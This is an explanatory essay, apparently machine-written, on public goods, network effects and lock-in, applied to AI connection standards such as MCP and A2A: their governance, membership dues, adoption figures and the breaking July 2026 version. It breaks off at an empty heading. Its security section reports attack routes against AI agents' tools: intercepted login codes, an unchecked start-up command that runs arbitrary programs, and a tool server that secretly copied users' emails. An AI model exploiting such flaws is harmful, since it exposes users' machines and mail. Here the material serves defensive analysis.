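# Technical standards, shared data and common rules for AI as public goods and network goods

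## Why shared goods are underfunded and why adoption tips

Markets often supply public goods and network goods badly. One person can use a public good, such as street lighting or national defence, without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A network good, such as the telephone, is more or less useful to each person depending on how many others use it. Developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on both kinds, including protocols (published rules for exchanging messages between programs), tests that compare AI models, shared data, and rules that many firms follow at once. Often no single firm owns these things or pays their full cost.

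Shared goods face two problems. Free riding leaves useful things unbuilt because each firm hopes another will pay. A coordination problem leaves firms on a poor standard, or on several incompatible ones, because no firm wants to move alone. The two look alike from outside because both leave a group without something all its members want, but their causes and remedies differ.

### Rivalry and exclusion

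Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. Paul Samuelson gave non-rivalry its modern definition in 1954, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* the idea goes back to John Stuart Mill and other nineteenth-century writers. Maxime Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits much of the two-property scheme to the economist Richard Musgrave, though Samuelson usually gets the credit for all of it. Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both properties together, in 1969, and in 1973 he introduced the four-way table now found in textbooks.

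| | One firm's use leaves less for others | One firm's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can keep non-payers out | Private good: an hour on a computer chip | Club good: a data pool open only to members |
| Nobody can easily keep non-payers out | Common-pool resource: a fish stock | Public good: a published protocol |

A published protocol belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because any number of programmers can read it and write software that follows it. A data pool belongs there too if its owners publish the files, but in the other right-hand cell if they restrict them to members. A rulebook is never used up either. A law benefits everyone who deals with the regulated firms, whereas a code of conduct whose benefits reach only the signatories is closer to a club good.

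The boundaries between these categories move with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were once a standard example of a public good because a station could not stop anyone from tuning in, but digital encoding made it possible to exclude listeners. Parts of one shared thing may also belong to different categories. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Eduardo Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that copying a dataset does not deplete it, but curating, documenting and hosting it and defending its licence take time and money. The files may therefore be a public good, while heavy use strains the server that holds them and the volunteers who correct them.

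AI models are hard to classify for the same reason. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces), but running a large one takes expensive hardware. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a free library so large that readers cannot find a book without hiring a guide. Economists call this kind of good an impure public good. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tried to measure how public each model is, using data from 2022 to 2024 and an index from 0 to 1. Meta's openly downloadable Llama scored 0.77 and OpenAI's ChatGPT scored 0.38. It is plausible that an open model would rank above a closed one, but the method is rough. Qwen, a Chinese model with a more permissive licence than Llama's, scored only 0.30 for non-rivalry, even though one person's download does not slow down anyone else's copy.

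### Ten firms and one test suite

Suppose ten firms would each gain $1 million from a good suite of tests for AI models, and the suite would cost $6 million to build. Together the firms would gain $10 million, so the suite is worth building. But no firm will build it alone, because it would lose $5 million. If all ten split the cost, each pays $600,000 and ends up $400,000 ahead. But a firm that stays out while the other nine pay can still use the tests, and it ends up $1 million ahead. Each firm therefore has an incentive to stay out, and if they all do, the suite won't be built.

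The firms might try to remove the temptation not to pay by agreeing that nobody pays unless all ten sign, so that one refusal means no tests for anyone. But this threat isn't credible. If one firm refuses, the other nine would still gain 9 from a suite costing 6, and the firm that refused knows they will be tempted to go ahead without it. If a firm's signature really is indispensable, that firm can hold out for a discount.

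In a 1939 footnote, Musgrave gave what Desmarais-Tremblay identifies as the first clear statement in English of the free-riding argument. When many people pay for a service, one person paying less makes no notable difference to the supply, so the others do not retaliate. But if everyone pays less, the service shrinks. Some earlier writers had mentioned people who paid less for this reason, then set them aside as a "pathological group".

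Mancur Olson, an American economist, extended the argument to every group with a common interest in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts: rational, self-interested people will not act for the group unless the group is quite small or something compels or induces them to. Small groups escape because one member may care enough to pay for everything. In Olson's notation, that happens when

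F > C / V

where V is what the good is worth to the whole group, C is what it costs, and F is the fraction of V that goes to the member in question. With ten equal firms, F is 1/10 and C/V is 6/10, so nobody builds the suite. Now let one of the ten value it at 7 instead of 1, perhaps because it sells a model that it expects to do well on the tests. The group's total gain rises to 16. The keen firm's fraction is 7/16, the cost is 6/16 of the total, and the condition holds. That firm pays 6, comes out 1 ahead, and the other nine use the tests for nothing.

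Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Free use by the nine does no harm, and the group is 10 better off than without the suite. But the large firm buys only as much as it wants for itself, so a group with one keen member gets the good, but usually too little of it. Suppose an extension to the suite, covering languages in which the large firm has few customers, would cost 3 and be worth 2 to that firm and 0.5 to each of the others. The group would gain 6.5 for an outlay of 3, but nobody builds the extension because it would cost more than it is worth to any single firm.

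In a very large group, no single member's payment makes a visible difference. Olson saw only two ways to get members to contribute: compulsion, as with taxes, or a selective incentive, which is a benefit that goes only to those who contribute. A firm that helps pay for a shared test suite, for example, might get early results or a vote on what the tests measure.

People in laboratory experiments contribute more than this theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone gives everything, each student leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Purely selfish players would all give nothing and keep their €10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players typically contribute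 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group. Contributions rise when players can talk face to face and fall as the game repeats, though never to zero. Students playing for small sums are weak evidence about corporate budgets, but the decline with repetition is still a warning for any shared good that needs money every year. A test suite is one example, because it needs new questions once developers have trained their models on the old ones.

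### Ten firms and two standards

Suppose next that the same ten firms already use a standard, A, to connect their programs. A is worth 2 to each user plus 1 for every other firm that uses it, so with all ten on A each firm gets 2 + 9 = 11. A newer standard, B, is worth 4 plus 1 for each other firm that uses it, so if all ten moved to B, each would get 13. No firm has to pay to switch, and all ten would prefer to be on B together. But a firm that moves alone gets 4 instead of 11, so no firm will move alone.

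The comparison changes as others move:

| Other firms already on B | Worth of staying on A | Worth of moving to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 13 |

A firm does better to stay on A when three others are on B, but better to switch to B when four are. Below this tipping point the group slides back to A, while above it each switch makes the next one more attractive until all ten firms are on B. A firm that firmly expects four others to be on B will switch without waiting to see them there, so if all ten expect the switch, it happens.

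Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built the classic model of this dependence on expectations. They called the effect of one buyer's choice on other buyers a network externality. The effect is direct for telephones, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. It can be indirect for computers, since a machine that sells well attracts more software. For cars, it can come from servicing, as few mechanics know how to repair an unusual model. The size of the network depends on compatibility. Owners of different brands of record player formed a single network because all the brands could play the same records.

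In Katz and Shapiro's model, each buyer would pay a basic amount for the product, which varies from buyer to buyer, plus an extra amount that grows with the expected size of the network. Buyers form their expectations first, firms then decide how much to sell, and the model keeps only outcomes in which the expectations prove correct. There can be more than one such outcome. Suppose, with numbers chosen to fit the model's equations, that two firms have incompatible products and no production costs. The keenest buyer's basic amount is 4, and the extra amount is 5 for a network of 3 buyers and 6 for a network of 5. If buyers expect each firm to have 3 customers, each firm sells 3 units at a price of 3 and earns 9. If they expect one firm to have 5 customers and its rival none, the favoured firm sells 5 units at a price of 5 and earns 25, while the rival could not sell anything even at a price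 of zero. The firms are equally good and have the same costs, so the two outcomes differ only because buyers expected different things.

The same example shows why a leading firm may refuse to make its product work with a rival's. If the products were compatible, all buyers would belong to one network. The firms would sell 3.5 units each at a price of 3.5 and earn 12.25 each, before the cost of making the products compatible. Buyers' surplus would almost double, from 12.5 to 24.5, but the leader's profit would fall by half. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with good reputations or large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

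The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied when a group fails to make a switch that all its members want. In a 1985 paper, they showed that the group will switch if its members choose one after another and each knows what the others prefer. If the ten firms choose between A and B in this way, the last will choose B if the nine before it have. The ninth firm knows this, as does the eighth, and so on back to the first, which can move to B confident that the rest will follow. But if firms cannot tell whether the others would welcome B, each may wait for someone else to begin, leaving the group on A. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

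In a second paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner found another cause. When many users already have the old standard and the change has to be gradual, those who switch early bear most of the losses from temporary incompatibility. In the table, the first firm to move gives up 7 and the fourth gives up 1. The same model can also produce the reverse, excess momentum, in which newcomers rush to a new standard and strand the users of the old one. If nine of the ten firms moved to B and the tenth could not, the nine would get 12 each instead of 11. The tenth would drop from 11 to 2, a loss equal to the others' combined gain.

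### Why payment cures one problem and expectations the other

A firm that is sure the others will adopt standard B wants to adopt it too, and nobody has to enforce the promise afterwards, because a firm that abandoned B on its own would lose 11. Certainty makes the test suite harder to fund, because a firm that is sure the other nine will pay has every reason to keep its 0.6. Preventing free riding therefore requires someone to collect payment or exclude firms that don't pay, while firms can coordinate on a standard once something makes a common choice believable, such as a joint announcement, a commitment by a few large users or an order from a big customer.

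Excluding firms can make a network good less valuable to its members. Keeping one firm out of the test suite does not harm the members, but keeping it out of standard B reduces the benefit to each of the nine members by 1. This is one reason why firms that charge for almost everything else often give their protocols away.

Most real standards involve both problems. Somebody has to write and maintain a standard before anyone can adopt it, and others can free ride on that work, as with any public good. Firms may also want a common standard but disagree on which one, since each would rather not rewrite its own products. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways to settle such disputes. In a committee, firms talk before they commit. Under market leadership, one firm commits irrevocably, and the scheme works if the others follow. Farrell and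 Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once.

A converter, which translates between two standards, can remove the need for firms to agree on one. If it let a firm on B deal with A's users with no loss, the first firm to move would get 4 + 9 = 13, more than the 11 it gets by staying on A, and would move at once. If the converter preserved only half the value of each connection, moving first would yield only 8.5, so no firm would do it. In this example, the converter must preserve more than seven ninths of the value of each connection before any firm will move first.

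### The best shot and the weakest link

Both examples so far depend on a total, either the money paid towards a suite or the number of firms on a standard. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had generally assumed this summation rule, but that other rules are also common. If three firms put 1, 2 and 6 units of effort into a shared good, the group gets 9 under summation. If the good is a barrier that an attacker can cross at its lowest point, the group gets the smallest contribution, 1, which Hirshleifer called the weakest-link rule. If the good is a test that everyone can copy, the two weaker tests add little and the group gets the largest contribution, 6, which he called the best-shot rule.

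The rule changes the incentive to free ride. A firm guarding a stretch of wall cannot rely on its neighbours' efforts, because its own gap lets the attacker in. If it expects the others to build to a height of 2, it has good reason to build to 2 but none to build to 3. Weakest-link goods thus resemble coordination problems, and the remedy is to assure each member that the others will keep up, or to help a member that cannot. With a best-shot good, a second attempt adds almost nothing once a good first one exists, so every firm has a reason to wait for another to act first. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which subjects played in sequence under all three rules, strongly confirmed the prediction.

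The test suite is mainly a best-shot good, so one suite that everybody trusts is worth more than ten mediocre ones. This makes one committed funder more useful than ten half-hearted ones. It also explains why such a suite may go years without an owner and then suddenly get a very good one.

### How lasting is lock-in?

Expectations that hold a market to one standard may hold it to an inferior one. Paul David argued this in 1985 using the QWERTY keyboard layout, and Brian Arthur did so in 1989 with a theory of increasing returns. In Zhang and Zhang's summary of the two, strong network effects and high switching costs can lock a market into an early technology even when a better one is available. Small early events may decide which technology later users inherit.

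Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that lasting lock-in to an inferior standard has rarely been shown. Showing it requires evidence that B is better than A by more than the cost of switching. If rewriting software for B would cost each firm 3, and so leave everyone with 10 instead of 11, staying with A would be the right decision. They also argue that if a switch would make everyone better off, somebody can use ownership and contracts to profit from arranging it. Finally, they argue that some supposed network externalities work only through prices, so they transfer value from one party to another without reducing the total.

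The ten-firm example supports the argument about incentives but also shows its limit. If a company owns B, it must first cover the losses of the first four firms to move, which are 7, 5, 3 and 1, or 16 in all. The other six then move without help. The switch makes the ten firms 20 better off in total, so the owner can charge each of them a little under 2, recover its 16 and keep a profit. Lock-in to A would therefore not last long. But once everyone is on B, a firm that leaves on its own gets only 2, so the owner could raise its fee from 2 towards 11 before any single firm had reason to leave. If B is an open standard, nobody has the same reason to put up the 16, because nobody can charge that fee.

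In a survey of work on switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer take a view closer to David and Arthur's. Markets with incompatible products can tip to monopoly, after which new firms struggle to enter. Firms, especially dominant ones, often profit more when competing products are incompatible, even where this is inefficient. They therefore probably choose incompatibility too often, and Farrell and Klemperer favour "thoughtfully pro-compatibility public policy".

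Networks sometimes collapse. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that the social network MySpace quickly lost its users after Facebook arrived, and that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist alongside Facebook. They also doubt that network effects matter much in the market for AI models. They argue that developers now improve models mainly by having them practise in purpose-built virtual environments, so a large user base and the data it brings matter less than they did. This is a good argument about models, but it does not apply to protocols, because their whole purpose is to connect one firm's products with another's.

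Neither side has shown that lock-in is the normal case or that it never happens. The example suggests that lock-in is more likely when users find it hard to switch standards one at a time, no converter makes the two standards compatible, and the better standard has no owner willing to pay for the switch.

### Four routes of provision

A sponsor is a firm that develops a shared good largely at its own expense, as Olson's large member does. It may do so because it sells something that goes with the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Ronald Coase's finding that ships often paid for British lighthouses through dues collected in port, where a harbour could turn them away. Mill had thought that only a state would build lighthouses, because no one could charge a passing ship. Similarly, a company can publish a protocol for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user)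 and sell the models behind them. Sponsors are quick because they need nobody's agreement, and a well-known sponsor also helps to settle what everyone expects. But users come to depend on the sponsor. Tan and colleagues note that companies such as Meta can stop releasing open models, or tighten the licences on future ones, whenever they choose.

Firms that will not rely on a sponsor can form a club, which shares the cost among its members and keeps others out. Ten firms that each pay 0.6 for a members-only test suite have solved their free-rider problem. Some value is still wasted, because an eleventh firm that values the tests at 0.3 will not pay 0.6 to join, although admitting it would cost the members nothing. A club must also be able to keep non-members from using its good, which is easier with a database than with an idea. It needs enough initial members to be worth joining, so it faces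 a small tipping problem too.

Only the state can compel payment. It can also settle expectations quickly by making a standard compulsory or by giving legal advantages to those who follow it, as the European Union does with the technical standards for its AI law. But a government does not know what a test suite is worth to each firm, and a firm that expects to be billed in proportion to its answer will understate the value. Economists have devised payment schemes under which firms do best by answering honestly, but these tend to be very expensive. Public money may also displace private money, though apparently not by much. Studies of American public radio found that each extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by 12 to 19 cents. With network goods, there is also a risk that officials will make A compulsory and so rule out B. Tan and colleagues accept such risks for AI. They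 want public funding for running open models as well as training them, because published weights are of little use to people who cannot afford the hardware.

Economists overlooked the self-governed commons longer than any other route. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains the whole value of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. On that view, only private ownership or coercion can save the pasture. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and mountain pastures, and found communities that had managed these resources for centuries without selling them or handing them to a government. She later received the Nobel prize in economics for this work.

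Ostrom drew eight design principles from the successes and failures, and Garrido-Merchán applies them to AI. A lasting commons clearly defines the resource and who may use it. Members take amounts that suit local conditions and their own contributions. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the members, penalties start small and grow with the offence, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities let the group organise itself. If the resource is part of a larger system, smaller governing bodies operate within larger ones.

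Ostrom's principles depend largely on communication and repeated dealing, which fits the laboratory finding that people give more after they have talked. It is less certain whether the principles suit digital goods, since most of her early evidence came from places where neighbours could see who was taking too much water. A dozen firms that pool data under contract can meet most of her conditions, but the anonymous users of a dataset that anyone may download can hardly meet the first, which is a clearly defined group of users.

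## How AI agents came to share connection protocols

A language model on its own can only produce text. To look up an order or change a calendar entry, it needs other software to carry its request to an outside program and bring back the result. Until late 2024, developers generally wrote that software separately for each combination of AI application and tool. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, then published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of message formats that any application and any tool can use. Anthropic's main rivals adopted MCP within about a year, a rare case of the AI industry converging on one standard.

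### One tool call from start to finish

MCP connects clients to servers. A server makes a tool or a store of data available in the standard format, and a client is the part of an AI application that exchanges messages with servers. In an example adapted from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's preview of its latest version, a user asks an assistant what a company's files contain about otters.

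The client requests a list of tools from the server, and the server returns each tool's name, purpose and expected inputs. The application gives this list to the model along with the user's question. The model chooses the tool called "search" and fills in the word "otters". The client sends the server a short message with the request type (a tool call), the tool's name and the search word. The server runs the search and returns the results, which the model uses to write its answer.

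Some tools need permission before they act, for instance to delete three files. The server then returns a question, and the client shows it to the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. The server's author doesn't need to know which company's model is in use, so the same server can work with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

### A thousand connectors or 110

Suppose 10 AI applications each need to reach the same 100 tools. Without a shared protocol, developers must write 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs a client and each tool needs a server, which makes 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. An eleventh application would need another 100 connectors without the protocol, but only one client with it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a response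 to this "N × M" problem, which earlier plug-in systems had handled poorly.

The saving depends on how many applications use the protocol. One application with 100 tools needs 100 connectors without the protocol and 101 implementations with it, so a company that kept MCP for a single product would have saved nothing. With two applications, the same tools need 200 connectors without the protocol and 102 implementations with it.

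The saving is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because agents that use the same message format can still interpret a message differently. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 protocols for AI agents in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most carry messages reliably but do little to settle what the messages mean. An agent can receive a valid request to book a flight to Springfield without learning which Springfield the sender meant. Developers fill such gaps with extra instructions and custom code, which brings back some of the work the protocol was supposed to remove.

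### Why Anthropic gave it away and rivals took it

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra, who still works at Anthropic, proposed an open protocol to a colleague there, Justin Spahr-Summers. The two built it in a few months. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), the protocol was released that November with a client in Claude's desktop application and servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other popular systems. Anthropic, as sponsor, had paid for this work so that the first adopters would have something to connect to.

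Anthropic sells access to its models, which are worth more to customers when they can reach the customers' files. A company is more likely to write a server if it also reaches ChatGPT and Gemini users, so an open format could bring Claude more servers than one that worked only with Claude, though rivals could use those servers too. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that smaller firms tend to favour compatibility, since Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI in 2024.

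Rivals had more reason to hesitate. A company that builds its products around a competitor's protocol gives that competitor some control over them. Once switching would be expensive, the competitor might change the format to suit its own models, hold back a feature that others need or put new versions under a stricter licence.

OpenAI announced support for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol in March 2025, four months after its release and nine months before Anthropic gave up control of the project. OpenAI therefore can't have required formal neutrality before adopting it. The open licence already gave some protection, because anyone who disliked Anthropic's decisions could copy the code and develop it separately. That protection weakens as a network grows, since a copy with no users is worth little. By December 2025, companies had much more to lose if Anthropic changed its mind than they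 had in March.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with backing from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg. In the launch announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), AWS's head of agent products said that a neutral owner would let developers "invest confidently" in the standard, and Cloudflare's technology chief spoke of building agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in".

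Some evidence suggests that the transfer changed behaviour as well as reassuring people. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, a joint extension that lets a tool display forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the new governance with making this collaboration possible. But Nalley chairs the foundation's board, and the extension appeared only seven weeks after the transfer, so some of the work had probably begun earlier.

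### What members of the foundation buy

The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers. The table combines its price list with an analysis of its charter in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026).

| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight, all taken) | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
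| Gold | $200,000 | One seat between them | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None | None |

Organisations outside the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October 2026, up from 146 in February. The board decides on the budget, recruitment and new projects, while the technical committee reviews proposed projects and sets requirements for them. Neither body runs MCP, and the maintainers it had before the transfer still control technical decisions, as the Model Context Protocol project promised when it announced the move. Two lead maintainers have final authority, and six core maintainers work under them.

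A company does not have to join the foundation to use MCP, build products on it or propose changes to it. The rules set no formal requirements for contributors, and more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project. Free riding is easy, so the foundation relies on selective incentives, benefits that only members get. Dues buy committee seats, the chance to lead working groups, posts on the foundation's blog, speaking opportunities and conference discounts. Platinum members also get direct influence over which projects the foundation accepts.

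Members' influence on the board is not proportional to their fees. Eighteen gold members joined at the launch. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 more in February, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists another 4 in May. With 7 more in October, at least 47 organisations have joined at this level, not counting any that joined over the summer. At list prices, those 47 owe more than $9 million in total and share one board seat, while the eight platinum members owe $2.8 million and have eight seats, which new members cannot buy.

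The day after the launch, a participant on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, called this "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied on the same list, in *Agentic AI Foundation*, that comparable bodies also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. Both descriptions seem fair, because somebody has to pay for administration, and access is one of the few things a foundation can sell when its main product is free. The access has not always been easy to use, either. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), published on the foundation's own site in June 2026, reported that members arrived wanting to contribute but found the route "foggy".

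Most silver members probably pay because the dues are small. A firm with fewer than 100 employees that already belongs to the Linux Foundation pays $5,000, which is less than the cost of an engineer spending a week or two adapting to a change the firm wasn't warned about.

### Agent2Agent and the division of labour

MCP connects an agent to tools, while a separate group of protocols lets one agent pass work to another. IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) a month later. A2A has since absorbed IBM's protocol, according to Xiong and colleagues. The merger was probably easier than most because both protocols were too new to have many users who would lose by it.

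In A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. A travel agent program might read the card of an airline's agent, send it a booking task, follow its progress and collect the ticket, all without access to the airline agent's instructions or plans. This suits companies that want to cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it makes the cause of a failure, and who is liable for it, harder to determine.

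A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes A2A and MCP as complements. MCP is "vertical", linking an agent down to its tools and databases, and A2A is "horizontal", linking agents as equals. Xiong and colleagues accept this division and describe the field as a set of layers that don't compete with each other.

The uses of MCP and A2A overlap. A developer can put an agent behind an MCP server and present it to other agents as a tool. MCP also has an extension called Tasks, contributed by AWS, for jobs that take a long time. The server accepts a job and gives the client a reference, which the client uses to check on the job later. A2A handles long jobs in much the same way. The two protocols could therefore compete for some of the same work, although common ownership makes an outright contest less likely. More than 150 organisations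 back A2A, but backing a standard commits a company to very little, and many of the same companies back MCP.

### How much do people use MCP?

MCP's software development kits are packages of ready-made code for building clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of these kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a monthly figure of about 90 million a year earlier. The total since launch has passed 5 billion.

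These figures count copies, and nobody knows how many people or working products they represent. Automated systems often download a new copy whenever they rebuild or test a program, so one busy company can generate thousands of downloads a day. Totals also depend on which kits are counted. On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put monthly downloads at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put them above 400 million. The nearly eightfold rise in a year is better evidence than any single total, because the same flaws affected the count at the start of that year. Even so, some of the rise may come from coding agents that rebuild programs repeatedly.

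Server counts differ even more. The MCP project claimed 10,000 active servers in December 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential servers two months later. The number can hardly have grown sevenfold in that time, so most of the gap must come from differences in what was counted as a server.

For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a program that collected listings from six online marketplaces over 14 days. The sites advertised almost 50,000 servers in total, but many projects appeared on several sites. The program gathered 17,630 entries and discarded empty placeholders, inactive copies of other projects and entries with no code that could run. Only 49.1% of the entries remained. On one large marketplace, MCP Market, the share was 26.4%. After further clean-up, the researchers had 8,060 servers and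 341 clients to study.

Guo and colleagues checked that each project contained real code, which is a weaker test than connecting a client and calling a tool. Some of the surviving half may not have worked, so their result is best read as an upper limit on the share of listings that were usable in 2025.

Records kept by the owners of tools are better evidence of use than either kind of count. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month. Honeycomb is one company in a technical market, so its figure can't represent use as a whole. MCP has almost certainly become the common standard, since ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support it, but it is much less certain how much work passes through it.

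### The July 2026 break

Standards need changes, but the wide use that makes a standard valuable also makes it hard to change. MCP's original design assumed one application connecting to one server on the same laptop. The client opened a session with an initial exchange of messages, and both sides stored information about the session until it ended. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this failed at scale because a large online service runs many copies of the same server, and a client had to keep reaching the copy that held its session data. Operators had to add systems to route each message to the right copy or to share the data among all the copies.

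The version published on 28 July 2026 removed sessions. Every message now carries the protocol version and everything else a server needs to answer it, so any copy of the server can handle any request. An online shop that needs to keep track of a basket gives the basket a number, and the model includes that number in its next call.

The old and new versions of MCP are incompatible. As Priyadarshini (2026) explains in *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions*, a client that supports only one version fails with a server that supports only the other. A program that supports both acts as a converter and works with either version, but its developer has to maintain both.

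The amount of work depends on who supports both versions. In the example with 10 applications and 100 tools, it is smallest if the 10 applications do. That takes 10 extra implementations, and the 100 server authors can move when they choose. If the applications drop the old version instead, all 100 authors must move at once or lose their users. The companies behind the major applications, most of which sit on the foundation's board, can therefore decide how much of the work falls on everyone else.

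The benefits are also uneven. Cloud companies such as AWS, Cloudflare and Google welcomed the change because it makes servers cheaper to run in large numbers, as did several smaller firms that host servers. The project's maintainers describe it as one of the features developers requested most often. Someone who runs one server on a laptop gains almost nothing from it and will still have to rewrite code eventually.

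The planned removal of Sampling, a feature that allowed a server to use the language model of the application calling it, has a less visible cost. With Sampling, a small developer could offer a tool that summarised documents without having an account with any model provider. The maintainers now advise developers to have their servers call a provider directly. As noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* observes, this moves the cost of using a model onto whoever builds the server.

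The maintainers admitted there would be "some migration cost" and said they did not intend breaking changes to become normal. Jaiswal notes that MCP previously had no formal policy on removing features. Under the new rules, a feature must remain for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal. This notice period covers sampling but did not cover sessions, although developers can keep running the old version for as long as other programs support it.

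Adapting takes time even for well-resourced projects. A2A made its own incompatible changes in version 1.0, and the JavaScript kit followed four months after the specification, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide. The project maintains kits in six programming languages and releases them at different times. A company whose agents use two of those languages may have to wait for the later kit or run both versions of the protocol in the meantime.

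### Who pays for security?

The internet's history suggests that security is one of the hardest things to add to protocols late. Early internet protocols were designed for a small community of researchers who trusted each other. Bucknall and colleagues describe how slowly security measures spread after the internet outgrew that community. Engineers standardised HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017. DNSSEC, a system for verifying internet addresses, dates from 2005 and remains below 10% adoption.

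The technology worked in both cases, but each site bore the cost of upgrading while much of the benefit went to others or came only once others had upgraded too. HTTPS finally spread after the non-profit project Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates free, browsers began to warn users about unprotected sites, and the American government required HTTPS on its own sites.

Bucknall and colleagues see the same pattern beginning in MCP. Early versions let an unfamiliar client register itself automatically with a server that required a login. A study they cite tested servers that used this method and found flaws in 96.6% of them. Some of these flaws let attackers intercept login codes. The maintainers introduced a replacement in November 2025 but kept the old method so that existing software would still work. The July 2026 version marks the old method for removal, but it still works.

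Another dispute shows the conflict between safety and compatibility more clearly. In April 2026, the company OX Security reported that MCP's official kits pass a start-up command from a client's settings straight to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the settings can run any program on the machine. One proposed remedy was to start only verified servers, which would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic replied that MCP treats those settings as trusted and that application makers must protect them. That boundary may be reasonable for one application, but it leaves every application maker to solve the same problem separately, which is the kind of duplication MCP was meant to end.

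The protocol itself is not short of money. At list prices, the platinum and gold members alone owe more than $12 million in dues, and the maintainers who lead MCP all work for the eight platinum companies. The July 2026 version also tightened several security rules. Money is more likely to be short for the thousands of servers that other people write, often without pay. An agent that uses ten servers may be only as safe as the least safe of them, and its user can rarely tell which one that is. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked properly through 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider.

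Guo and colleagues found that 11.2% of servers contained code that might call sensitive functions, most often for logging in to accounts. Many servers also depend on the same few outside code packages, so a flaw in one package could affect many servers at once. The researchers report that 40.9% of servers had been updated within 90 days and that 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. The second figure is hard to reconcile with a protocol that was only about a year old, and it may include projects that existed before they added MCP. These findings do not measure actual harm, and Bucknall and colleagues say they have not shown that MCP already has a security deficit.

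The proposed remedies follow the history of HTTPS. Somebody could scan servers automatically for free, the official kits could warn users about unverified servers, and large customers could refuse to buy those servers. Scanning is a best-shot good, meaning one good scanner would be enough for everybody, and the foundation is an obvious body to pay for it. MCP's official registry of servers does not yet scan code, a feature deferred to a later version.

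### Who controls the specification?

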